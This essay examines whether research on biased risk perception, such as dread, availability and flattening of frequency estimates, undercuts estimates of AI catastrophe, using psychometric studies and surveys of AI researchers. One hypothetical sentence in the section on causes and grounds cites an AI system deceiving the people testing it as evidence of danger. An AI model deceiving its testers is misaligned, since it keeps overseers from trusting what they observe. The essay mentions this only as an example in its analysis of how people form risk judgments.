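# Do findings about biased risk perception undercut estimates of AI catastrophe?

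## What risk-perception research found about dread, novelty and feeling

Risk perception research is the branch of psychology that studies how people judge hazards and why their judgments so often differ from mortality statistics. The field took shape in the 1970s, when governments and engineers were arguing with the public over nuclear power, pesticides and food additives, and a small group of psychologists in Oregon set out to measure what the two sides disagreed about. The popular, simplified version of their findings is that people fear whatever is new, dreadful and out of their control, while experts rely on statistics.

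The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence, where it is harder to settle. AI researchers, heads of AI companies, forecasters and members of the public have all put probabilities on an AI catastrophe. "Catastrophe" may refer to human extinction, to a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, or to mass death, and an estimate means little unless the reader knows which. The estimates differ widely, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. One could explain them by the psychology of the people who give them, saying that the worried are frightened and that the calm have grown used to the technology or make their living from it. Whether such explanations weaken the estimates depends first on what the psychologists measured, which was narrower than popular accounts suggest.

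### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how risky or how beneficial 30 activities and technologies were, including bicycles, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. The participants then rated each item on nine seven-point scales, which covered qualities of a hazard other than the number of people it kills. Four were whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how precisely the people exposed know the risk, and how precisely science knows it. The others were whether skill or care can avert the harm, whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread, and how likely death is if something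 goes wrong.

Nine scales are too many to reason with, and they overlap. The psychologists therefore ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for scales that rise and fall together across the hazards and replaces each such bundle with a single underlying dimension. A few rows of data are enough to show the idea. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. Their participants gave these average ratings:

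| Hazard | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Likely to be fatal | Harm is delayed | Unknown to those exposed | Overall riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 6.00 | 4.49 | 5.57 | 2.36 | 2.63 | 34 |
| Food colouring | 2.56 | 2.06 | 2.60 | 5.65 | 5.04 | 17 |
| Bicycles | 2.33 | 1.61 | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.22 | 20 |
| Nuclear power | 5.97 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 4.39 | 3.59 | 64 |

Aviation and nuclear power score high in all three left-hand columns, while food colouring and bicycles score low. The delay and ignorance columns also move together, but there food colouring scores highest and aviation is near the bottom. Across all 30 hazards, dread ratings correlated at 0.75 with ratings of fatality and 0.68 with ratings of catastrophic potential, but at only −0.19 with ratings of how little the exposed people know. Two dimensions together accounted for 84% of the variance in the averaged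 ratings.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, gave the standard description of the two dimensions. Dread combines a gut feeling of terror with lack of control, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential. Unknown risk combines novelty, unobservability, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding. This work belongs to the psychometric paradigm, a research tradition in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the dimensions behind the ratings.

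Dread has held up better than novelty. Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two dimensions to predict how risky people had called each hazard, and obtained roughly

riskiness = 35.3 + 4.4 × dread − 4.5 × unknown risk,

where a hazard that is average on a dimension scores zero on it. The equation accounts for 60% of the variance in average riskiness. The minus sign runs against the popular version, because at equal dread the better-understood hazards got the higher risk scores. Handguns, smoking, police work and firefighting are old, well understood and high on the list. In 1978 the newness of a hazard had almost no correlation with its perceived risk (0.05). When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, newer hazards did come out as riskier, but so did hazards whose risks the exposed people know precisely. With 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales, no single one of these coefficients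 deserves much weight.

The dimensions have also shifted. In 1978 the dread scale loaded about equally on both factors, and involuntariness and lack of control became part of the dread factor only later. Nuclear power was an outlier on unknown risk in 1978 but ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards in 2013. People's ranking of the hazards by risk, however, changed little in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83).

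### Feeling and imagination as shortcuts

Dread is a feeling, and Fox-Glassman and Weber observe that the 1978 scales captured emotion some two decades before emotion became a central topic in decision research. Slovic and other psychologists later proposed a mechanism by which feeling shapes judgments of risk, the affect heuristic. People asked about the dangers of a technology seldom have the evidence to hand, so they answer from their overall good or bad feeling about it. If they like the technology, they call its benefits high and its risks low, and if they dislike it they do the reverse.

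Danger and benefit often go together in the world because societies tolerate dangerous things mainly when they are useful. A person who relies on the affect heuristic will instead judge more dangerous things to be less beneficial. The 1978 and 2013 studies found no relation between the average risk and average benefit of the 30 items, but this does not test the heuristic. In the 2013 study, each participant judged only risks or only benefits, so a participant's feeling about an item could not influence both judgments. Experiments that do test the heuristic give people information about something's risk or benefit and measure whether their judgment of the other changes.

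In a related shortcut, the availability heuristic, people judge an event likely if they can easily recall or imagine it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, concluded that merely discussing an improbable hazard may therefore make it seem more probable. Their example was recombinant DNA, where leading scientists raised the remote danger of newly created organisms escaping and soon regretted it, as ever scarier scenarios drew the most publicity. Availability can also lead people to underestimate a danger. The same paper cites research on people living on flood plains, who took the worst flood in recent memory as an upper limit and could not picture one that had never happened. The heuristic therefore predicts that people will overestimate an unprecedented hazard if they have vivid images of it and underestimate it if they have none.

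### Experts, lay people and annual deaths

The best-known claim in this literature is that experts and lay people judge risk differently. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked League members, college students, members of a local Active Club and a group of risk experts to rate the 30 items. They then compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, while those of the three lay groups had correlations between 0.50 and 0.62. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous item, while the experts rated it far lower.

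The lay participants' risk ratings could be predicted almost perfectly (a multiple correlation of 0.95) from their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous year, together with their ratings of dread and lethality. They seem to have meant more by "risk" than the number of deaths. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, and they apparently took risk to mean expected deaths per year. Part of the gap is therefore a disagreement about what the question meant, and a participant who gives extra weight to a hazard that might kill 100,000 people at once has not thereby made a mistake about probability.

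*Facts vs. Fears* argues that the gap between expert and public views of nuclear power does not show which side is more accurate. The ease or difficulty of imagining an accident can feed public fear, and it can also keep experts from noticing ways a system might fail. Professional car mechanics showed the second effect when they looked at a diagram of reasons a car might not start, from which researchers had removed several major causes. The mechanics should have assigned about 44% of failures to "all other problems", but they assigned 22%. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would collapse, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it.

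Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences, such as age, education and gender, that also correlate with risk judgments. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, found only one earlier study, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, that had checked the size of expert and lay risk judgments against the true values. Its experts were a mixed group of 15 people. These findings don't establish that experts are no better than anyone else, but the claim that experts go by the numbers rests on very few experts and on hazards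 for which data already existed.

### Ratings, frequencies and single events

Participants in most of these studies did not state probabilities. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scaled the others to match, so a score of 20 meant twice as risky. The instructions were to consider the risk of dying, but they did not specify a population or a threshold of harm. A score of 64 for nuclear power therefore cannot be too high or too low in the way a forecast can. It can only be judged by whether it makes sense relative to the other scores.

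Some experiments did ask for quantities that have a true value. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues had people estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. People consistently overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. *Facts vs. Fears* also describes specific errors. Participants thought that accidents killed as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed about as many as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many.

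If this pattern carried over to an AI catastrophe, people would overestimate a small probability, but that is a large extrapolation. Deaths from botulism or tornadoes recur every year, so people can estimate their frequency from remembered cases, and researchers can check those estimates against the actual figures. An AI catastrophe would happen at most a few times, and perhaps once.

Participants' estimates also depended heavily on how researchers asked for them. In one experiment, participants who estimated directly how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die gave an average of 393. Others learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die, and their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000. In the study of causes of death, researchers first told some participants that 50,000 people a year die in motor accidents and others that 1,000 die of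 electrocution. Both figures were accurate, but the first group gave higher estimates for most other causes, in some cases by a factor of five.

The early studies came closest to the AI question when Slovic and colleagues asked how many people nuclear power would kill if the coming year were a disastrous one. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. But respondents were estimating how many people would die in a disastrous year, not how likely such a year was, so a person could give the highest figure on the list while thinking such a year almost impossible.

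### Averages and individuals

The psychometric studies mostly explain why the average person rates one hazard above another, but the puzzle with AI is why people give such different answers about a single hazard. This makes an objection by the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg important here. In *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches*, he called the psychometric model's apparent power a "statistical illusion" that comes from working with averages. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, wrote that the model explains only around 20% of the variance in individuals' raw answers.

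Suppose that dread determined the average rating of every hazard exactly, and that individual answers varied around each average with four times the variance among the averages. Dread would then account for all the variance among the averages, but only 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, of the variance among individual answers. Someone who saw only the averages would greatly overestimate how well a person's dread predicts that person's judgment. Fox-Glassman and Weber concede this problem in their own results, which also rest on averages and probably make people look more consistent than they are.

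Sjöberg also questioned the model's choice of factors. He found that adding another, whether a hazard seems unnatural, improved the model considerably, and Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* describes work in which this unnaturalness, rather than newness or dread, accounted for most of the opposition to nuclear waste sites. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* (2006) he criticised the whole received view, including the belief that experts stay "objective" and free of subjective influences. Not everyone accepts his low figure. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that two factors of the classic type, catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, explain individuals' answers better than critics had supposed. Even so, a factor that distinguishes nuclear power from bicycles may not explain why some people worry more than others, and only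 data on AI can settle whether it does so for AI.

### The people who give the estimates

The old division into experts and lay people fits AI badly. In 1979, experts' risk judgments could be checked against annual death counts, but no such counts exist for an AI catastrophe. Instead, several groups each know something relevant. AI researchers are people who publish in machine-learning venues; many of them work on areas such as vision or speech and have no particular reason to study catastrophes. Safety researchers work on preventing harm from advanced AI, so they know the arguments about its dangers best. Builders are the staff and leaders of companies that develop frontier systems, the most capable of the day. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions that resolve within months or a few years. The public is everyone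 else, as sampled by opinion polls.

These groups overlap. A safety researcher who works at a frontier company and publishes at machine-learning conferences belongs to three of them and may appear in a survey of any one. The groups also differ in more than knowledge. Builders earn their living from the technology, most safety researchers chose their field because they already thought the danger was serious enough to work on, and AI researchers who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Any of these differences can produce a gap between two groups' estimates. Rowe and Wright found the same problem in comparisons of experts with the public.

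## How a finding of bias can weaken a probability estimate

Writers have used psychologists' findings about how people misjudge hazards to explain away both worry about AI and the lack of it. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, start from estimates that put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts). They take these to mean that the threat is low, and look for other causes of the public's fear. Most of the causes they suggest are psychological. People dislike uncertainty, and general-purpose AI has no clearly defined use. Dread makes a technology seem riskier, as the affect heuristic predicts, although they concede that hardly anyone has studied this for AI. The press reports harms more than successes, and most films about AI, from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*, have shown it as a threat. They think the main cause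 is that people know too little about the technology, and that education would reduce the perceived threat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, had argued nearly the reverse in a 2008 essay, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He discussed errors in judging dangers to humanity in general, such as availability, overconfidence and scope neglect (the tendency to care little more about a million deaths than about a thousand), and argued that several of them lead people to dismiss catastrophes they have never seen. He also cautioned that any true but uncomfortable idea will resemble some known psychological error.

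Both sides draw on much the same research and would correct the estimates in opposite directions. A laboratory finding about bias gives a reason to revise a particular group's estimate only with the help of five premises:

1. Some factor, such as dread, shifts people's judgments of hazards away from what their evidence supports.
2. The factor is at work in this group's judgment of AI.
3. It shifts the probabilities that people state, and not only their ratings of how risky something is.
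4. The shift is large enough to matter.
5. The group has no independent reasons that would support about the same estimate without the factor.

Hilliard and colleagues offer evidence that media coverage and familiarity with AI shape attitudes toward it. They do not estimate how much either factor changes a probability, or ask what reasons worried people would give.

### Causes and grounds

Every belief has causes, so finding the cause of a belief does little by itself to discredit it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, an engineer might think AI is dangerous because she watched a system deceive the people testing it, which is evidence for her belief. If she thinks so only because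 a film frightened her as a child, the cause of her belief is not evidence for it.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) explains when the cause of a belief undermines it. A debunking argument has two premises: some process explains a person's belief, and that process does not track the truth, as when someone flips a coin to decide what to believe. Kahane adds that the process must explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for other processes that do track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but this does not discredit relativity. Fear may likewise have led a safety researcher to read about AI. If the arguments she read then convinced her, her fear explains why she has an opinion, but not why she holds that particular one.

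Dread also may not always pull judgment away from the evidence. Only some of the qualities that make up the dread dimension are relevant to probability. How many people a disaster would kill has no bearing on how likely it is, so it is a mistake to raise the probability on that account. Lack of control is relevant, because an accident that nobody can stop is more likely to end in catastrophe. Someone who dreads AI because they doubt that people could control it may be responding partly to a good reason for a higher estimate.

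A critic also cannot assume that a factor found in one group is present in another. In *Rating the Risks*, lay groups' ratings were related to dread but experts' ratings were not, so a critic who relied on that study alone could not apply the finding about dread to experts. Only data on AI researchers, builders or superforecasters themselves can show whether they are subject to a given bias about AI.

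### From ratings to numbers

Much of the evidence people cite in this debate concerns attitudes. Hilliard and colleagues report, for instance, that nearly twice as many regular users of generative AI as non-users are optimistic about it. But a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Learning how bias affects probability estimates requires a study in which people gave estimates that could be checked.

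*Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978) is the closest study available. Slovic and colleagues asked students at the University of Oregon about the frequency of 41 causes of death, then looked for what predicted their errors. Other participants rated how often they had encountered each cause, in their own lives or through the media, and how likely it is to kill someone who suffers it. Staff of a research institute estimated how many people each cause kills in a typical fatal episode. The researchers also counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days.

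After the researchers allowed for true frequency, newspaper reports were the best single predictor of error in the students' estimates, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups. The correlations were weaker for the number killed per episode (0.29 and 0.40) and close to zero for lethality (0.04 and 0.08), which belongs to the dread dimension. This is a weak test of dread, because the researchers did not measure the feeling itself and few of the causes of death kill many people at once. The results give some support to the idea that vivid coverage shifts people's estimates.

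The effect of newspaper coverage on students' estimates depended on the question's format. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, yet the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often. Students who estimated the number of deaths from each cause put homicide only 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as suicide. Another group, asked which cause was more likely and by how many times, judged homicide about five times as likely on average. A bias may therefore be mild under one response format and severe under another, even when both ask for numbers.

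### How large the errors were

Slovic and colleagues separated two kinds of error in the students' estimates. The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, and a smooth curve through their answers captures this pattern. The remaining gap between the curve and the answer for a particular cause is an error specific to that cause, and any effect of vividness or fear would appear there. The table divides some of the errors this way for the 39 students whom the researchers told the number of motor-accident deaths. A multiplier below 1 is an underestimate, and the last two columns multiply to give the total error, apart from rounding.

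| Cause | True deaths a year | Students' estimate | Total error | Flattening | Specific to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | × 190 | × 96 | × 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | × 7.6 | × 4.2 | × 1.82 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | × 4.2 | × 2.4 | × 1.77 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | × 0.45 | × 0.21 | × 2.10 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | × 0.051 | × 0.094 | × 0.54 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | × 0.035 | × 0.072 | × 0.49 |

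The flattening causes the largest errors. People dread sudden disasters that kill many at once, such as tornadoes and floods. Estimates for those two were about 1.8 times the curve's value in this group, and 2.9 and 2.7 times among the students who had started from the figure for electrocution. The largest cause-specific error in either group was a factor of 9.3, for all accidents taken together. The two groups' deviations from their curves had a correlation of 0.91, so taking the median of many answers would not have removed these errors.

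Flattening can occur without fear. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) describes two ways this can happen. People may keep a roughly accurate tally of how often things happen but recall it with random error, which pulls their estimates towards the middle. Or they may estimate from categories. Someone who has no idea how many people die of lightning or ovarian cancer may still know that diseases kill more people than natural hazards do, and will guess near the average for each category. That guess is too high for the rarest causes of death and too low for the most common, but it keeps the overall error small and is a sensible use of poor information.

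Hertwig and colleagues tested four possible mechanisms on German participants, and two fitted the answers best and almost equally well. One was the noisy but unbiased tally. The other was a form of availability in which people count the deaths they can recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. Everybody would count zero deaths from an AI catastrophe, so this second method would push estimates down.

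Experiments on other topics suggest that flattening depends on how well people know the material. Slovic and colleagues repeated their paired comparisons with the frequencies of English words and occupations. The flattening disappeared for words, which people encounter constantly, and appeared only at very large ratios for occupations.

### The same errors in odds

To see what errors of this size would do to an estimate about AI, it helps to work in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. Odds are convenient here because evidence multiplies them. If an observation is four times as likely when a danger is real as when it isn't, it multiplies the odds of the danger by four. One can treat a bias as false evidence that has multiplied the odds by some factor *k*, and remove it by dividing:

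corrected odds = stated odds ÷ *k*

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%, and a critic says that the real figure is 1% and that fear accounts for the difference. A 10% chance is odds of 1:9 and a 1% chance is odds of 1:99, so the critic is claiming that fear multiplied the researcher's odds by 11. If the critic thinks the real figure is 0.1%, or odds of 1:999, the claimed factor is 111.

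The cause-specific errors in the 1978 study mostly fall well short of this. For events as rare as those deaths, multiplying the frequency is effectively the same as multiplying the odds, so the study's factors can be applied directly to the researcher's odds. Dividing those odds by 1.8 leaves a probability of 5.8%, and dividing by 2.9 leaves 3.7%. Even the extreme factor of 9.3 leaves 1.2%. A bias as large as the students' bias about tornadoes would thus be a good reason to cut an estimate of 10% by about half or somewhat more, but it would not make a serious risk negligible.

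A critic can reply that larger errors were common in the same study. The typical student misjudged the ratio between two causes of death by a factor of about 22, and students on average thought motor accidents were 356 times as deadly as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. These comparisons combine errors about two events, and much of one person's error is particular to that person. They do show that an elevenfold error in a single person's estimate would not be unusual. But to discredit the median of a large group, the critic would have to show that most of its members share an error of that size.

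Flattening is such an error, and it gives the critic a better argument than dread does. It raised the estimate of deaths from botulism by a factor of 96, so it could in principle turn a true 0.1% into something close to 10%. But flattening raises an estimate only if the true value is low. Students overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year (about 250 in the electrocution group) and underestimated deaths from more common ones. A critic who says flattening produced the 10% therefore has to assume that the true probability is small, which is the point in dispute. Someone who believed the true probability was 50% could use the same finding to argue that 10% is too low.

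### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Several biases can act on the same person at once, and they can offset each other. The car mechanics with the incomplete diagram underrated the causes it left out, giving them 22% instead of 44%. That lowered the odds from about 0.79 to 0.28, a factor of 2.8, which is close to the factor of 2.9 by which one group of students overrated tornadoes. If a researcher's dread multiplied her odds of a catastrophe by 2.9 while her failure to imagine unfamiliar ways for it to happen divided them by 2.8, her estimate of 10% would be almost exactly what it would have been without either bias.

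In practice nobody knows the two factors so precisely. Suppose each could be anywhere from 1 (no effect) to 3. If dread has its full effect and the failure of imagination has none, correcting for dread lowers a 10% estimate to 3.6%. In the reverse case, the correction raises it to 25%. Learning that both biases exist, but not which is stronger, is a reason to widen the range around the 10% estimate, but not to raise or lower the estimate itself.

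People cannot easily make the correction themselves either. In their last experiment, Slovic and colleagues told participants that uneven news coverage and memorable or easily imagined cases distort judgments of frequency. They instructed the participants to avoid these errors, but the participants could not.

### What remains after debunking

Suppose a critic has established the first four premises and the researcher has only her fear to go on. Kahane notes that showing a belief came from a process that doesn't track the truth removes the belief's support, but doesn't show that it is false or support the opposite belief. A coin toss, for example, is no evidence about whether it will rain.

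A researcher who drops her 10% estimate of AI catastrophe because of a finding of bias should return to whatever her remaining evidence supports. If she has little other evidence, she has lost her reason for saying 10% without gaining one for saying 0.1%. This is easy to overlook because a low number looks like the absence of an opinion. But anyone who says 0.1% is 99.9% confident that the catastrophe will not happen, and that confidence has causes too. It may come from the lack of any precedent, or from daily work with systems that have so far done no great harm.

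Most people who estimate the risk have reasons, and the quality of those reasons matters more than their origin. Kahane distinguishes someone who is led by a bad motive to look for good reasons, and finds them, from someone whose reasons are themselves products of the motive. Only the second person's belief is undermined. He also observes that debunking does the most harm where people run out of reasons and rely on intuition. Estimates of AI catastrophe seem vulnerable in this way. A researcher may have arguments for thinking that a system more capable than people would be hard to control, and those arguments should be judged on their merits. But they seldom justify choosing 10% over 3%. People choose a number within the range the arguments allow largely by feel, so a finding of bias has some force there. Where a distorting influence accounts for only part of a belief, Kahane's remedy is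 a "proportional lowering of justification".

He also says that anyone who debunks an opponent must first rule out that the same influence, or a similar one, shaped their own view. His example is the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who attributes conventional views on abortion and euthanasia to two thousand years of Christian dominance. Nietzsche would have said that Singer's utilitarianism was itself a residue of Christian morality.

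If a critic looks for bias on only one side of a disagreement, his conclusion depends on which side he chose. Suppose one researcher says 10% and another says 1%. A critic who looks for biases only in the first will conclude that the answer is about 1%, while one who looks only in the second will conclude that it is about 10%. Hilliard and colleagues come close to this mistake. They explain public fear by psychology but accept the estimates of 0.38% and 3% as they stand, although the odds of the second are eight times those of the first, so at least one must be far off. Their main explanation for worry is ignorance of the technology, which is an unlikely reason for AI experts to give the higher figure. A hostile reader could also accuse them of bias, since two of the three work for Holistic AI, a London company, and their paper recommends AI assurance, but that would not show that they are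 wrong.

Checking both groups for bias may show that one is more biased than the other. If dread tripled the odds that one group gives to AI catastrophe, and nothing comparable affected the other group, it would be right to correct only the first group's estimate. Justifying that correction would require measuring the bias in each group on questions about AI.

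## What surveys of AI researchers have measured

Most of what is known about AI researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe comes from surveys that AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who heads the project, led every round. Her team randomly assigned respondents to different wordings of similar questions, so the answers also show how much phrasing alone changes the probability that people give for an AI catastrophe.

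### Who received the survey and who answered

Grace's team finds researchers to survey through their publications. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The 2022 survey went to people who had published at the same two conferences. For 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal. It wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 replies (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

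AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the same six venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

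The table compares the survey rounds. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column gives the median answer to a question about human extinction or comparable disempowerment.

| Fieldwork | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment |
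|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

In late 2019 a separate team surveyed machine-learning researchers, whose forecasts gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 produced almost exactly the same date, so their dates do not seem to be a quirk of one team's methods.

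A single paper in one of the venues is enough to qualify, so a doctoral student who works on image compression counts as much as a professor who has studied AI risk for a decade. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) concedes that its respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill. The 2024 sample also probably underrepresents the companies that build the most advanced systems, because they now publish less at these venues.

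### Four ways of asking about extinction

Every respondent in 2023 got two kinds of question about an outcome as bad as extinction. In one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and estimated its long-run effect on humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

The other kind of question was a direct request for a probability, and each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions. About half got the general version, on how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Roughly a quarter got a version that named the cause, a human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the remaining quarter got a version limited to the next hundred years.

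The median estimate was 10% for the version of the question about losing control and 5% for all the others. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

These medians cannot all be right. Human extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction caused by advances in AI, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the group that read about loss of control gave a median twice as high, or 2.1 times as high in odds (1:9 against 1:19).

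Availability may explain the difference. The general version leaves respondents to think up a way for AI to end in catastrophe, while the version about control describes one. If so, the general version yields an estimate that is too low, because people overlook some of the ways it could happen, much as the car mechanics underrated the causes missing from their diagram. A sceptic can reply that naming a vivid cause makes people overestimate the risk. The survey shows how much the wording changes the estimates, but not which wording brings them closer to the truth.

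A factor of 2.1 is about as large as the errors students made about tornadoes and floods in 1978. An error of that size would turn 10% into about 5%, or 5% into 2.4%. This is a good reason not to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful, but the error is far too small to reduce either figure to 0.1%.

Wording changed the same researchers' forecasts of dates much more. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the same milestone 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined answer for 2023 was about 70 years later than the date for doing every task, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap was still 56 years in the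 2024 round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this gap as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues are more cautious because the two questions differed in other ways, such as only one telling respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Researchers who can place nearly the same event in 2047 or 2116 evidently have no settled forecast and construct an answer when asked. They probably produce their catastrophe estimates the same way, as one would expect if people choose a number by feel from a range that the arguments leave open.

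### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

In 2023 the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Newspapers can therefore accurately report two very different figures from the same survey.

The answers vary widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared the 2023 answers with those of AI models and calculated that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. When the median is 5%, an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it, so high answers pull the mean up by more than low answers can pull it down.

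The most worried quarter of respondents accounts for at least half of the 2024 mean of 18.3%, and possibly for as much as 85% of it. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the answers: a quarter of respondents said 1% or less, half said 10% or less, and three quarters said 25% or less. For the overall mean to be 18.3%, the averages of the four quarters must add up to 73.2. The three lower quarters can contribute at least 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 and at most 1 + 10 + 25 = 36, so the most worried quarter must average between about 37% and 62%.

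Bias can affect the mean and the median differently. Suppose that fear had inflated the answers of only the most worried quarter, and that without it each of them would have said 25%. Correcting for this would lower the mean by between 3 and 9 points but leave the median at 10%. Correcting for a bias lowers the median only if the bias affected people near the middle of the range. If it had doubled every respondent's odds, the correction would cut the median from 10% to 5.3%. The objection that a few frightened people produced the result therefore applies only to the mean.

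The skew also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the upper quartile (25%) is 15 points from the median (10%), while the lower quartile (1%) is only 9 points away. In odds, the lower quartile is further from the median, because going from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, while going from 10% to 25% multiplies them by 3. A geometric average of the odds would be lower than the 18.3% average of the percentages, but anyone computing it has to decide how to treat answers of 0%, since even one would make the result zero.

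Hanania concludes from the spread that the field cannot agree on anything and that an outsider can learn little from it. He has a point about individual estimates. The odds at the upper quartile (1:3) are 33 times the odds at the lower quartile (1:99), so whatever figure the evidence supports, at least a quarter of the researchers must have misjudged the odds by a factor of nearly six. The spread is enough to establish this, without any findings from psychology. But errors in both directions mostly cancel in the median, and the spread alone does not show that the errors tend to be in one direction.

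### Whether worry doubled

The median answer to the general version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median probably jumped because people answer in round numbers. If many respondents say exactly 5% and many say exactly 10%, a small shift of opinion can double the median. In the latest round, 51% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10%. If that share had been a few points lower, the median might still have been 5%.

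The rise in the mean could be partly chance. Kauk reports a standard deviation of 23 points for the 2023 answers. If about 750 people answered the general version in 2024 (half of the 1,489 who answered any version) and their answers varied as much, the 2.1-point difference would be about twice its standard error. A small but real increase is therefore likely. Some other answers moved the same way. The share of researchers who would feel most optimistic if AI progress were much slower rose from 5% to 9%.

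The groups also differed, because each round drew on authors from a different year and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. The 2024 answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

### The objection that the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that the survey questions presuppose the danger they ask about. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed such criticism after headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines were inaccurate because the 5% also covers permanent disempowerment that leaves people alive, and the answers don't show how much of it each researcher assigned to extinction.

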